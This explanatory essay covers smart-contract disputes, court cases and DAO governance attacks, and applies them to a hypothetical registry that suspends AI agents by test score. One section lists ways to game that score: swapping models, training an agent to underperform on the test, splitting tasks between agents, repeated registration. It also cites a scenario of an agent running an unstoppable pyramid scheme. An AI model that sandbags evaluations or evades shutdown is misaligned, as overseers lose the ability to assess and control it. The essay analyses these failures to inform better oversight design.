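Economists explain disputes like this one with the theory of incomplete contracts, according to which no agreement can cover everything that might happen. The parties cannot foresee it all, and bargaining over every possibility would cost too much. Minn gives the example of a contract for chicken that specifies the price, quantity and grade but not whether the birds are for stewing or broiling. A court can fill the gap by looking at trade custom. Without a neutral third party, whoever has more bargaining power can insist on their own reading.

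That power can shift during a deal. Once the seller has paid for the chickens and is paying to store them, the buyer can demand a lower price. A seller who expects this may buy fewer chickens, which leaves both sides worse off. Minn argues that a failed smart contract similarly favours whoever holds the coins, since the investors cannot take them back without that person's key. The DAO's attacker held the coins and still lost, because other people could change the ledger itself.

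Gaps are harder to notice in a program than in a written contract. Lawyers can see that the chicken contract doesn't mention broiling, but a program does something with every request it receives, including those its programmers never imagined. The DAO's code had no provision for a member who asked to split again halfway through a split, and it paid the member anyway.

Minn also compares The DAO with a 1990s attempt to write company law for post-Soviet Russia. Russian courts worked badly and some regulators were corrupt, so the American law professors Bernard Black and Reinier Kraakman helped design a "self-enforcing" law. It let large outside shareholders block bad decisions, in the hope that shareholders, directors and managers would police one another with little help from judges.

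The plan failed. Managers and controlling shareholders took assets for themselves, often destroying companies that could have survived. Much of this was already illegal, but nobody with the power to stop it did. Black and Kraakman later wrote that they had underestimated how much a working law depends on honest courts and prosecutors. By 1998, when Russia had adopted decent securities and bankruptcy laws, the managers who had profited were strong enough to resist enforcement.

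The comparison is limited because in Russia people broke good rules without being punished, whereas The DAO's program enforced a bad rule perfectly. A smart contract would have helped with some of the Russian problem by blocking payments that shareholders had not approved, but it would not have detected fraud in payments they had approved. Minn concludes that DAOs need courts to settle their disputes and regulators to bring cases. The DAO supports at least the need for courts, since the people who settled its dispute had a stake in the result.

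### Overrides since 2016

Operators of other ledgers have since gone further than Ethereum did. On August 30, 2026, an attacker borrowed $120.4 million from Tectonic, a lender on the Cronos blockchain, against tokens whose price had risen about a hundredfold in minutes. The companies and people who add blocks to Cronos stopped the ledger and discarded its last 10,961 blocks, almost two hours of history. *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026) explains that the rollback recovered about $111.2 million but also cancelled every unrelated transaction in those two hours. The rollback could not recover $9.19 million that the attacker had already moved to other ledgers.

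Daodu thinks Bitcoin and Ethereum are safe from such a rewind because thousands of independent operators would have to coordinate. That is probably true of a two-hour rewind, though Ethereum's operators coordinated a hard fork within five weeks in 2016, when the network was much smaller.

The developers of Polygon, the ledger that AAGATE would use to register AI agents, scheduled their own override for December 10, 2026. EconoTimes' *Polygon Sets Dec. 3 Salvador Test Ahead of Targeted POL Recovery Rollout* (2026) reports that this hard fork would recover coins from five blocked addresses linked to security incidents. A hard fork could also override an agent registry on Polygon.

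### A score that satisfies the contract

The contract in the example rule checks only whether an agent's score exceeds 60. A developer with a dangerous agent has several ways to stay within that rule:

- **Swap the model.** The developer registers a weak agent, which scores 40, and later connects a stronger model to the same private key. The registry still shows an active agent with a score of 40.
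- **Lower the score.** The developer trains the agent to do badly on the named test while keeping its skill at breaking into real networks.
- **Divide the work.** One agent finds weaknesses and another exploits them. Each scores 55 alone, and the rule never tests them together.
- **Try again.** Scores vary from run to run. Suppose an agent's scores average 63 with a standard deviation of 3, and follow the usual bell curve. It has about a 16% chance of scoring 60 or less on any one run. If the developer registers it ten times under different keys, the chance that at least one registration passes is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82%.

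None of these requires a programming error. Re-entrancy is a mistake in the order of two steps, and programmers now know to look for it. The contract in the example rule could have no such mistakes and still approve all four agents, because the number it checks is a stand-in for what the people who wrote it care about.

The contract's authors could close each gap once they noticed it, by tying the registration to a hash of the model's files, testing agents in groups and averaging several runs. Developers would then look for others. A human regulator can refuse an agent because its developer has obviously cheated, even if no rule mentions that way of cheating. The contract can't do this unless somebody has the power to override it.

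The example rule gives nobody the power to suspend one particular agent. Its jurors hear appeals from developers, so they can lift a suspension but cannot impose one. Token holders could suspend an agent that scored 58 by lowering the threshold to 57, but this would also suspend every honest agent that scored between 57 and 60. Outside the contract, hosting companies could refuse the agent on their own initiative, or the ledger's operators could change its entry with a hard fork.

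A fork would be a clumsy way to deal with one agent. On Ethereum, thousands of operators would have to install new software to act on a single test score. On a ledger run by a small consortium, a few members could make the change in an afternoon, but developers would have to trust them not to abuse that power. If some operators refused the change, there would be two registries. An agent could be suspended in one and active in the other, and hosting companies would have to choose which to follow.

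A better design would name the people who can override the contract and limit what they can do. For example, a panel might suspend any agent for 14 days, whatever its score, if it published its reasons and a court could review them. This would give officials discretion again, and supporters of automatic rules would object to that. But The DAO's code gave nobody the power to reverse the theft, and a group with its own interests in the outcome organised a reversal anyway.

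### What a fork cannot bring back

The override worked in 2016 because ether is an entry on a ledger, so changing the entry returned all the money. Ether that has left a ledger is harder to recover, as Cronos found, and some assets on other ledgers can't be recovered at all. After thieves took about $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, companies froze much of it, but the attacker kept $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer could freeze, according to the newsletter *Binance's $6.4B hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026). In one trade, the attacker accepted a loss of more than 12% to convert money into such assets.

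An AI model is more like the money that was not recovered. If the agent runs only on computers whose owners obey the registry, correcting an entry can stop it from doing further harm, but can't undo a break-in it has already carried out. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with a copy can keep running it, because changing the registry would not delete those copies.

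The 28-day hold protected The DAO's investors more than any of its voting rules did, because it gave people time to argue before the money was gone. An AI registry could copy it by listing each new agent as "pending" for a few weeks after it was scored, while outsiders looked for signs that the developer had gamed the test. The delay would have to come before the model's release, since a hold may have no effect afterwards.

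## Mango Markets, Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash in court

No court ever decided whether The DAO's attacker had stolen anything, because Ethereum's users took the money back themselves. Judges have since heard cases about several other programs that had already run. These cases raise two easily confused questions: whether a person who did only what a program allowed can still have broken the law, and who is legally responsible for a program that nobody can switch off.

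### How Eisenberg borrowed $110 million

Mango Markets was a DAO-run platform for trading, lending and borrowing cryptocurrency through smart contracts. Borrowers had to put up collateral, which the contracts valued using prices that oracles collected from outside exchanges. On October 11, 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg used this arrangement to withdraw about $110 million.

His method is easier to follow in round numbers:

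1. He opens two accounts. One sells the other a bet on the price of 400 million MNGO, Mango's own token, at 4 cents each. If the price rises, the buying account gains exactly what the selling account loses.
2. He buys MNGO on the outside exchanges. Few people trade it, so the price soon reaches 54 cents.
3. The oracles report the new price, and the contract credits the buying account with a gain of 400 million × 50 cents, or $200 million.
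4. He borrows $110 million of other customers' deposits against that gain and withdraws it.
5. He stops buying and the price collapses. The selling account cannot pay what it owes, so the gain vanishes, and the customers are left without their deposits.

The oracles accurately reported the price at which people were trading MNGO, but the contract had no way to detect that one man had produced that price.

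Eisenberg soon identified himself and negotiated with the DAO. He returned about $67 million, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. The DAO's members had voted to let him keep the rest and not to pursue criminal charges, but the vote did not bind federal prosecutors. The FBI arrested him that December.

### Whether the code's permission is a defence

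At Eisenberg's trial in April 2024, his lawyers argued that Mango Markets had allowed every trade, so he had broken no law. Prosecutors replied that he knew his scheme was illegal. Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* quotes their argument: "The more he pumped, the more he could steal." The jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

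In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian set aside all three convictions, but for different reasons. He vacated the two commodities convictions because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and prosecutors had not shown enough of a connection to New York to try him there. The government could bring those charges again, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) explains.

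The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence didn't show that he had lied to anyone. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing at trial showed that a borrower had to promise repayment. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" the judge wrote, as quoted in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Eisenberg also hadn't misstated the value of his collateral, since the platform had measured it automatically.

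The acquittal gives only limited support to people who believe that "code is law", though they welcomed it. The judge found no false statement, partly because Mango had no written terms. He did not hold that an act is lawful whenever a program permits it. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) adds that he did not treat Mango's features as relevant to Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges, which he judged by their effect on the wider market. So a platform's code may help to define what its users can expect of each other, but it does not govern what they do elsewhere.

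Prosecutors appealed, and filed their arguments that December. They say that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that Mango told borrowers in its user guide to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They also say that Mango's algorithm was no different from the software banks use to approve loans. People could change or pause it, and did so once they discovered what Eisenberg had done. The bank comparison is good up to a point. Someone who sends a forged payslip to an automated lender has plainly committed fraud, even if no human reads it. But Eisenberg inflated the real price of MNGO rather than submitting a false document, and the dispute is over whether that amounts to deceiving the lender. The appeal still appears to be pending. Eisenberg is serving four years for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators found when they arrested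 him.

Other defendants have borrowed his argument. James and Anton Peraire-Bueno, brothers who studied at MIT, took about $25 million from the owners of automated trading programs on Ethereum. These programs look for pending transactions and try to profit by trading just ahead of them. The brothers ran computers that add blocks to Ethereum. They offered a fake purchase as bait, and the programs placed orders to buy $25 million of rarely traded coins. The brothers then used an invalid signature to see the contents of the block before it was final, and replaced their purchase with a sale. A jury could not agree on a verdict in November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025).

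The brothers' lawyer told Judge Jessica Clarke in 2026 that Ethereum, like Mango, has no terms of service. She asked whether the penalty that Ethereum's software had automatically charged them for the invalid signature operated "like a rule," and he said it was only a "disincentive." The prosecutor answered that terms of service were irrelevant because the brothers had tricked people at nearly every step, and that the software was meant to stop anyone from altering a block, according to its published specifications. DL News' *MEV bros point to Eisenberg acquittal in high-stakes hearing* also reports the view of Coin Center, a think tank, that the prosecution would impose a "novel and alien code of conduct" on the people who run Ethereum.

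The defence does not give general immunity. In October 2026 a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering in connection with $53 million taken from the exchange Uranium Finance, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. Prosecutors said he had exploited bugs in the exchange's software. However, his lawyers mainly disputed "whose fingers were on the keyboard," according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. The verdict is therefore weak evidence of how a jury would treat someone who admitted using a bug and claimed a right to do so.

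### Serving papers through a chat box

In Eisenberg's case, prosecutors had a person to charge. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had a harder time with Ooki DAO, which controlled a program for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. US law generally requires a business that offers such bets to the public to register and to check who its customers are, and Ooki DAO did neither.

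The company bZeroX had built the program. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki. Kistner told members that the transfer would prepare them for regulators, because the founders could say they were unable to do anything once they had "given it all to the community." In September 2022 the company and both founders settled with the CFTC for $250,000. On the same day the CFTC sued the DAO itself, describing it as an unincorporated association of the token holders who had voted on how to run the business.

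An unincorporated association is a group of people who act together for a common purpose without registering as a company. A plaintiff can sue one but must first serve it with the court papers, and Ooki DAO had no office or named officers to receive them. The CFTC submitted the papers through the help box on the DAO's website and posted a notice on its discussion forum. Judge William Orrick of the federal court in San Francisco accepted this. After several crypto industry groups objected, he also ordered the CFTC to serve at least one token holder it could identify, and it served Bean and Kistner.

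He then held that the DAO could be sued as an association. Nobody appeared to defend it, and in June 2023 he entered a default judgment. He found that Ooki DAO was a "person" under the commodities law, fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down. Ian McGinley, the CFTC's head of enforcement, called the decision a "wake-up call" for anyone hoping to avoid the law by using a DAO.

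Judge Orrick ruled against the DAO as an entity and did not order any voter to pay, so the judgment is less alarming for individual voters than many accounts suggest. It was also a default judgment, so he accepted the CFTC's factual claims because nobody contested them, and the harder arguments about membership went largely untested. In its settlement with the founders, the CFTC went further and treated people who had voted their tokens as personally liable for the association's debts.

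CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from that theory, objecting that Congress had never made voting a ground for liability and that the theory would discourage people from participating in governance. Her objection is strong, because under the theory a holder who votes for customer checks becomes a member of the association, while one who owns far more tokens but never votes does not.

### When token holders become partners

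Private plaintiffs have used partnership law instead. Under US state law, people who carry on a business together for profit can form a general partnership even if they sign nothing and don't intend to form one, and each partner is liable for all of its debts. If a partnership of a thousand token holders owes $50 million, a creditor may demand the full amount from any one of them, and that person must then try to recover the others' shares from them.

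An early case of this kind also involved the program behind Ooki DAO. In 2021 a thief tricked one of its developers with a phishing email, obtained private keys and took about $55 million. Nineteen customers sued, and in March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let them proceed on the theory that holders of the governance token were partners. He found the claim plausible but did not decide whether anyone had to pay.

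*Samuels v. Lido DAO* extended the theory to large investors. Lido deposits customers' ether in Ethereum's proof-of-stake system. Andrew Samuels bought its governance token in 2023, lost money, and claimed that the DAO had sold an unregistered security. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument that Lido could not be sued because it was only software, reasoning that people ran it and made decisions for it. He found it plausible that three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, were partners, since Samuels had alleged that they took a real part in running Lido. He dismissed the claim against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged little more than an investment. This too was a ruling on whether the case could continue.

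DAOs have responded by setting up legal entities. Werbach, Micheler and Kremer write in *Foundations of Decentralized Organizations* that many now have one, such as a Cayman Islands foundation or a Swiss association, partly to protect members from unlimited liability. Wyoming, Tennessee and Vermont have created special legal forms for DAOs, but scholars disagree about whether these are necessary. In the book that Werbach and his co-editors introduce, Nina Raiser argues that the special forms help DAOs avoid being treated as partnerships, while Shawn Bayern thinks an ordinary limited liability company is flexible enough.

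### A program that nobody owned

Tornado Cash, a service for making payments on Ethereum private, differed from Ooki DAO, whose voters could change its program, because no one could change its main contracts. A user deposits a fixed sum, say one ether, into a pool with many other people's money and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws one ether to a new account by submitting a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the withdrawal matches some deposit without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to alter or remove these pools. A DAO governed some of the surrounding software, and an attacker briefly took over its votes in 2023.

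The privacy attracted both ordinary users and thieves. On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including $455 million stolen by Lazarus Group, which hacks for the North Korean government. GitHub removed the project's code the same day, and Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, froze about $75,000 in accounts belonging to the service, but the pools kept running.

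Six users challenged the sanctions. They said they wanted privacy for lawful reasons, and one had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine. They lost at first, but on November 26, 2024, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

The case depended on the meaning of "property." The sanctions were based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the president to block property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can ordinarily keep others from using it. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools. Even under the sanctions, anyone with an internet connection could still use them, including the North Koreans.

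The Treasury answered that its regulations define property broadly enough to include contracts and services. The judges replied that a contract needs at least two parties, and a smart contract without an owner has no second party. They said it was not a service either, because a service requires someone to perform it. They accepted that the Treasury had a real problem with software that criminals could use and nobody could stop, but said Congress would have to update the law.

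This decision covered only one statute and only the contracts that nobody could change. It did not excuse the people who had written them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, but said it remained "deeply concerned" about North Korean hacking and money laundering. A month later the trial judge in Texas barred the Treasury from enforcing the old designation.

### The developers on trial

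Prosecutors pursued Tornado Cash's founders instead. Dutch police arrested one of the three, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the sanctions began. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for laundering about $1.2 billion. The judges rejected the argument that he was powerless over the pools, reasoning that he had helped design a service that could not be stopped and had no serious barriers to abuse. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 a court released him with electronic monitoring to prepare his case.

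US prosecutors charged the other two founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023. The verdict form in *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) lists three charges of conspiracy against Storm: to commit money laundering, to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, and to violate the emergency powers act that was also the legal basis for the sanctions. In August 2025 the jury convicted him on the money transmitting charge and could not agree on the other two.

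The government's case focused on the parts of Tornado Cash that Storm could still control. He and his partners ran the website through which most people reached the pools, and could have screened users there. According to prosecutors, they knew criminals were using it and carried on because they were making money from it. Storm's lawyers said that he had written lawful privacy software, never held a customer's money, and could not have stopped anyone from using the pools directly. yyctrader's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* identifies this "non-custodial" design as central to the defence.

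Custody matters here because a court can easily treat someone who receives money and sends it on as a money transmitter, while Storm's conviction requires treating someone who maintained a website the same way. Bitcoin Fog, an older mixing service, took possession of its customers' coins, and an appeals court upheld its operator's conviction in 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the dispute was over where the case should have been tried and whether the forensic evidence was reliable.

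More broadly, developers worry that they cannot know who will use their work. The DeFi Education Fund, which lobbies for the industry, told the court that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. That is an overstatement, because prosecutors had to convince jurors that Storm knew about the criminals and chose to keep helping them. But one prosecutor gave the worry some support by implying that even people whose money was mixed with criminals' money might be liable, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*.

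The government has been inconsistent about prosecuting developers. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that merely writing code without ill intent was not a crime. Prosecutors in New York still want to retry Storm on the two undecided charges. Judge Katherine Polk Failla has postponed that trial to April 26, 2027, and as of late August 2026 she had not ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). In February 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to protect developers from such prosecutions.

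Punishing Storm cannot stop the pools. Criminal law can deter other developers and courts can close a website, but the *Van Loon* judges were right that nobody can turn off a contract that has no controls. The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 received funds through Tornado Cash, four years after the sanctions.

### AI agents with their own money

Investigators could find the founders of Tornado Cash. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that AI agents could make even this difficult. In their main scenario, someone tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes, and it launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which may be impossible to take down. If the agent operates under a pseudonym on computers scattered across a network, there may be no obvious way to disable the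 agent or compensate the victims.

The incidents Marino and Juels cite are much smaller. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, and an attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000. Both transfers would have been easier to undo at a bank. Marino and Juels recommend testing agents' skill with blockchains before release and building kill switches into the contracts the agents create. Some lawmakers already require certain smart contracts to have a shut-off function. But a kill switch would do little about a malicious operator who left it out. The paper's list of places where control remains possible is probably more useful. Exchanges can refuse to convert an agent's coins, and the companies that issue digital dollars can freeze them.

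Suspension under the example rule works only if hosting companies refuse to run the agent. An agent that holds its own cryptocurrency could pay a company that never joined the scheme to keep running it.

### A score of 17 entered as 71

Suppose the laboratory measures a harmless agent at 17 but an employee types 71. The oracle posts 71, the contract suspends the agent as its code requires, and the developer loses a month of sales before the jurors restore the agent. If a dangerous agent scores 71 but the ledger records 17, the contract also follows its code and leaves the agent running, and the agent breaks into a hospital's network.

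The people involved would face different claims and could receive different court orders. The table assumes that US courts would apply roughly the principles in the cases above, though nobody has tested them on a scheme like this.

| Who | After a wrongful suspension | After a missed danger | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's developer | Is the injured party | Is the likeliest defendant | Withdraw or repair the agent |
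| The laboratory | May owe damages for a careless score | May owe damages if it had a duty to the hospital | Post a corrected score |
| Token holders | May be liable if they count as partners | The same, with more risk for those who raised the threshold | Vote for a new threshold |
| The contract's authors | May be liable for a bug, but this contract had none | The same | Change the code, if they kept the power to |
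| Hosting companies | May have broken a contract with the developer | May be liable if they knew of the danger | Start or stop the agent |

In the first case, the laboratory is the obvious party to sue, because it made the mistake and can be located. The jurors could also reverse the suspension, but the rule doesn't let them award compensation for the lost month. If they refused to restore the agent, a judge could order the laboratory to post a new score, assuming the contract accepted corrections. If the contract didn't, the judge would have to order the hosting companies to run the agent despite the ledger entry. That would solve the developer's problem even though the ledger would still be wrong.

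In the second case, neither the jurors nor the token holders can suspend that agent alone, so the quickest remedy is again an order to the hosting companies. If the agent runs abroad or on the developer's own computers, the hospital may only be able to claim damages.

The token holders' legal position is uncertain. A scheme that charges fees and lets holders profit from rising token prices looks like a business, and a court might call its active voters partners. Partnership law would fit a nonprofit scheme less well. The risk matters even if no court ever holds voters liable. The universities, charities and careful experts whose votes an AI scheme would most want are the most likely to worry about unlimited liability, while speculators who vote under pseudonyms have less to fear from it.

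Ordinary written terms can fix some of these problems. A judge overturned Eisenberg's wire fraud conviction partly because Mango had never told its users what borrowing required. The example rule also has no terms. A developer who swapped in a stronger model after the test could argue that the contract compares a score with 60 and contains no promise about which model stays connected to the key. The registry should therefore make each developer sign a plain statement that the tested model is the one in use, that the developer has not trained it to fail the test, and that the written rule prevails over the code. A false statement would be much easier to prosecute than a clever use of the contract. The terms should also say that suspension does not give a developer the right to run a dangerous agent elsewhere, so that nobody can call suspension a mere disincentive, as the Peraire-Buenos' lawyer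 called Ethereum's penalty.

The scheme also needs a legal entity with insurance, a known address and the power to correct an entry. Developers and victims could sue it, and a court could give it orders. Designers may resist, because a person who can change a contract is easier to hold responsible than one who has given up that power. Kistner hoped to escape responsibility by giving it up, but this failed for both him and his DAO. In *Tulip Trading v van der Laan* (2023), the Court of Appeal in England found it arguable that Bitcoin's developers owed a duty to help an owner who said he had lost his keys, though the claim ended without a trial. Morshed Mannan and Primavera De Filippi, in the book that Werbach and colleagues edited, argue that such duties would stifle innovation and threaten financial stability. Their concern is reasonable for volunteers who maintain a payment network, but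 much weaker for people who set out to decide which AI agents may operate, because those people have chosen to hold power over others and can arrange in advance for someone to answer for it.

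## Takeovers by buying votes, from Beanstalk to Term Labs

If a DAO lets token holders change its rules, a stranger who acquires enough tokens can change them too. He can propose a payment to his own account, approve it with his own votes, and wait for the contract to pay. He doesn't need a bug like the one in The DAO, because the voting system is working as designed.

### A majority borrowed for one transaction

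Beanstalk was an Ethereum project that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited money in it received votes in proportion to their deposits. Under an emergency procedure, a proposal at least a day old took effect immediately if it had two thirds of the votes.

In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to hand over everyone's deposits, waited a day, and then used flash loans to win the vote. A flash loan is one that the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If he doesn't, the ledger cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender takes almost no risk and asks for no collateral. The attacker's single transaction did five things:

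1. Borrow about $1 billion in digital currencies.
2. Deposit the money in Beanstalk, which gave the attacker more than two thirds of the votes.
3. Vote for the proposal and trigger the emergency procedure.
4. Withdraw the deposits.
5. Repay the loans.

Beanstalk lost about $182 million, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026). The attacker kept less than half of that, because much of the loss was in Beanstalk's own currency, which collapsed.

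*Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes supporters' argument that token voting rewards good decisions, because token holders gain or lose money with the project and so have a reason to govern it well. Beanstalk's attacker had most of the votes but no interest in what happened to the project after the attack.

### When a takeover pays

Suppose a DAO has S tokens and a vote counts only if a fraction q of them take part, a requirement called a quorum. If A tokens will vote against the attacker, he can be sure of winning with N tokens, where N is at least qS and greater than A. Let p be the average price he pays per token and V the value of control to him. The takeover is profitable if

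N × p < V

In a DAO with a million tokens priced at $2 each, a 5% quorum, and a $5 million treasury, an attacker needs 50,000 tokens to meet the quorum. If holders of 6% of the tokens vote against him and no one else votes, he needs just over 60,000 in total to win, which would cost about $120,000.

His actual costs could be higher or lower. Buying many tokens at once drives up the price, but he may be able to resell them later. Balietti and colleagues point out that he can even profit from a fall in the price by betting against the token before he votes to damage the project. But if the holders of more than half of all tokens reliably vote against him, he can't win at any price unless some of them sell.

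Few DAOs come close to that turnout. A study of 342 DAOs that Balietti and colleagues cite found average participation of 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% at ordinary corporations. Another study found that turnout had fallen over time, to 1% or 2% in the latest votes it covered. Even at Uniswap and Compound, two of the best-known DAOs, holders cast fewer than 10% of tokens in an average vote.

The votes that people do cast are concentrated. In the sample of 342, voters who each supplied more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together had 76.2% of the voting power. A separate study of 872 DAOs found that in 7.54% of them, or about 66, developers, administrators and other insiders had enough votes on average to decide matters alone.

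Concentrated token ownership can protect a DAO from outsiders, since nobody can outvote a founder who owns 60% of the tokens and votes with them. But members must then trust the founder. These measurements all predate the 2026 takeovers, and averages are a poor guide to half-abandoned projects, which are the cheapest to take over.

Low turnout can make buying votes unnecessary. In June 2026 a vote with low turnout put a new group in charge of Abracadabra, which issued a digital dollar. White reports in *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks* that the group promised to revive the project, but wallets under the project's control later moved about $8.3 million of its treasury without explanation. Two wallets voted on the proposal to close the project.

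### Half an ether against $8.5 million

Term Labs runs Term Finance, a lending platform on Ethereum that keeps customers' deposits in vaults. Each vault had its own DAO. Depositors received shares in the vault, but to vote they had to convert the shares into a separate governance token, and almost nobody did. The largest vault had about 2,838 shares, and its depositors had converted roughly 0.05 of a share.

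On August 17, 2026, an attacker deposited 0.5 ether in this vault, received 0.485 shares and converted them all into voting tokens. Those shares were only 0.017% of the total, but converting them gave the attacker 90.66% of the voting tokens. Within minutes the attacker proposed emptying the vault.

The proposal needed a majority of the votes cast and participation by 5% of the voting tokens. *~$10.26M Lost* (2026), an analysis by the security firm BlockSec, identifies the flaw that both tests set percentages of the voting tokens but no minimum amount of money or number of people. The attacker passed both tests alone with half an ether, but a little over 0.05 ether, worth about $120, would have been enough to outvote everyone else even if they had all objected.

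The proposal stayed open for six days, and nobody stopped it. *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (Anmol, 2026) explains that the attacker had copied the title and wording that the vault's managers used for routine changes. That wording told depositors to vote yes to veto the change. According to BlockSec's account of the code, a yes vote counted in favour of the attacker's proposal, so a depositor who followed the instructions would have helped the attacker.

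Term also had a timelock, a compulsory delay between the passing of a vote and its execution. It was set at just over seven days, but the proposal's first instruction reduced it to zero. Sawinyh (2026), in *Term Finance*, found that the vault was empty twelve seconds after voting closed. Twenty-two minutes later, a second wallet took some or all of the money from five other vaults, using votes that had cost about a dollar. Each of the second wallet's proposals was titled "...".

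Sawinyh, who wrote within hours of the theft, disputes that the attacker bought a majority. He argues that Term's system treated silence as consent, so any stake would have been enough. BlockSec's later reading is more convincing because it follows the tests in the contract and explains why the attacker voted at all. Sawinyh is right that the attacker owned a tiny share of the deposits, which is why the takeover was so cheap.

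Term Labs confirmed the attack without giving a figure for the loss, which the security firms PeckShield and CertiK both estimated at about $8.5 million. The cost of the votes is less certain. Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface* repeats press reports that they cost $951, which implies a price of about $1,900 per ether, since the attacker spent half an ether. Sawinyh gives the price on the day of the theft as $2,387, which would make the cost $1,194. Whatever the price of ether, the attacker put in 0.5 ether and took 2,841.74 ether from the largest vault, about 5,700 times as much.

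A quorum based on all the shares would have raised the cost of the attack but might not have prevented the theft. If 5% of the vault's shares had to take part, the attacker would have needed to deposit about 150 ether. The vault would still have paid out about 18 times that amount, and the attacker would have got the deposit back with everything else. A much higher quorum could have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked the managers' ordinary business because so few depositors voted.

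### Neutron and the other takeovers of 2026

Neutron is a blockchain in the Cosmos family of connected ledgers. Its developers had moved it into long-term maintenance by June 2026, but its applications still held customers' money. In September someone bought $20,199 worth of its governance tokens and passed a proposal that gave them control of two of those applications, Astroport and Drop. Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026) reports that the buyer registered the tokens for voting 12 minutes before the vote closed.

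The attack exposed about $9.5 million. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, traces most of it to ledgers that their operators stopped in time, and $1.8 million to the attacker's Ethereum account. The figure for the purchase price comes from a researcher's posts. Cosmos Hub, the central ledger of the Cosmos family, confirmed the attack and the recovery.

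The table compares these two cases with an attempt on the lender Moonwell, which The Block also describes.

| Target in 2026 | Spent on votes | At stake | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonwell, March | About $1,800 | $1.08 million threatened | 600 to 1 |
| Term Labs, August | $951 to $1,194 | $8.5 million taken | 7,100 to 8,900 to 1 |
| Neutron, September | $20,199 | $9.5 million exposed | 470 to 1 |
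| | | $1.8 million kept | 89 to 1 |

BonkDAO, which manages funds for the joke currency Bonk, reportedly lost about $20 million in July, more than any project in the table lost. In October an attacker won a last-minute vote at the lender Hifi Finance, created 25 million new governance tokens and moved about $1 million of customers' collateral. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* attributes this account to a single researcher, known as Spreek, so it is less certain than the account of Term Labs.

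The ratios are for the easiest targets. Buying control of a busy DAO costs far more, but it is still possible. In 2024 a large trader called Humpy bought enough of Compound's tokens to pass a proposal to send part of Compound's reserves to a vault under Humpy's control. Many users called this an attack, though the vote was successful under Compound's rules.

### Who can stop a vote

Since Beanstalk, many DAOs have used vote snapshots, which count the tokens people held at an earlier moment, such as when a proposal was created. A snapshot makes flash loans useless, because the borrower has to return the tokens in the same transaction. It would also have forced Neutron's attacker to buy before the proposal appeared. Snapshots don't require members to trust any official, so they fit the original idea of a DAO better than any other defence. Term Labs used snapshots too, but its attacker got around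 them by buying votes a few minutes before making the proposal.

A timelock gives people time to react to a proposal, and without one an attacker can finish before anybody has seen it. Bitcoinist reports that in June 2026 someone bought a majority in a project called Token of Power, then proposed, approved and carried out a takeover within a single block, taking about $1.58 million. Term's mistake was to let a proposal abolish its own delay. Programmers can avoid this by making any change to the delay take effect only after the existing delay has passed.

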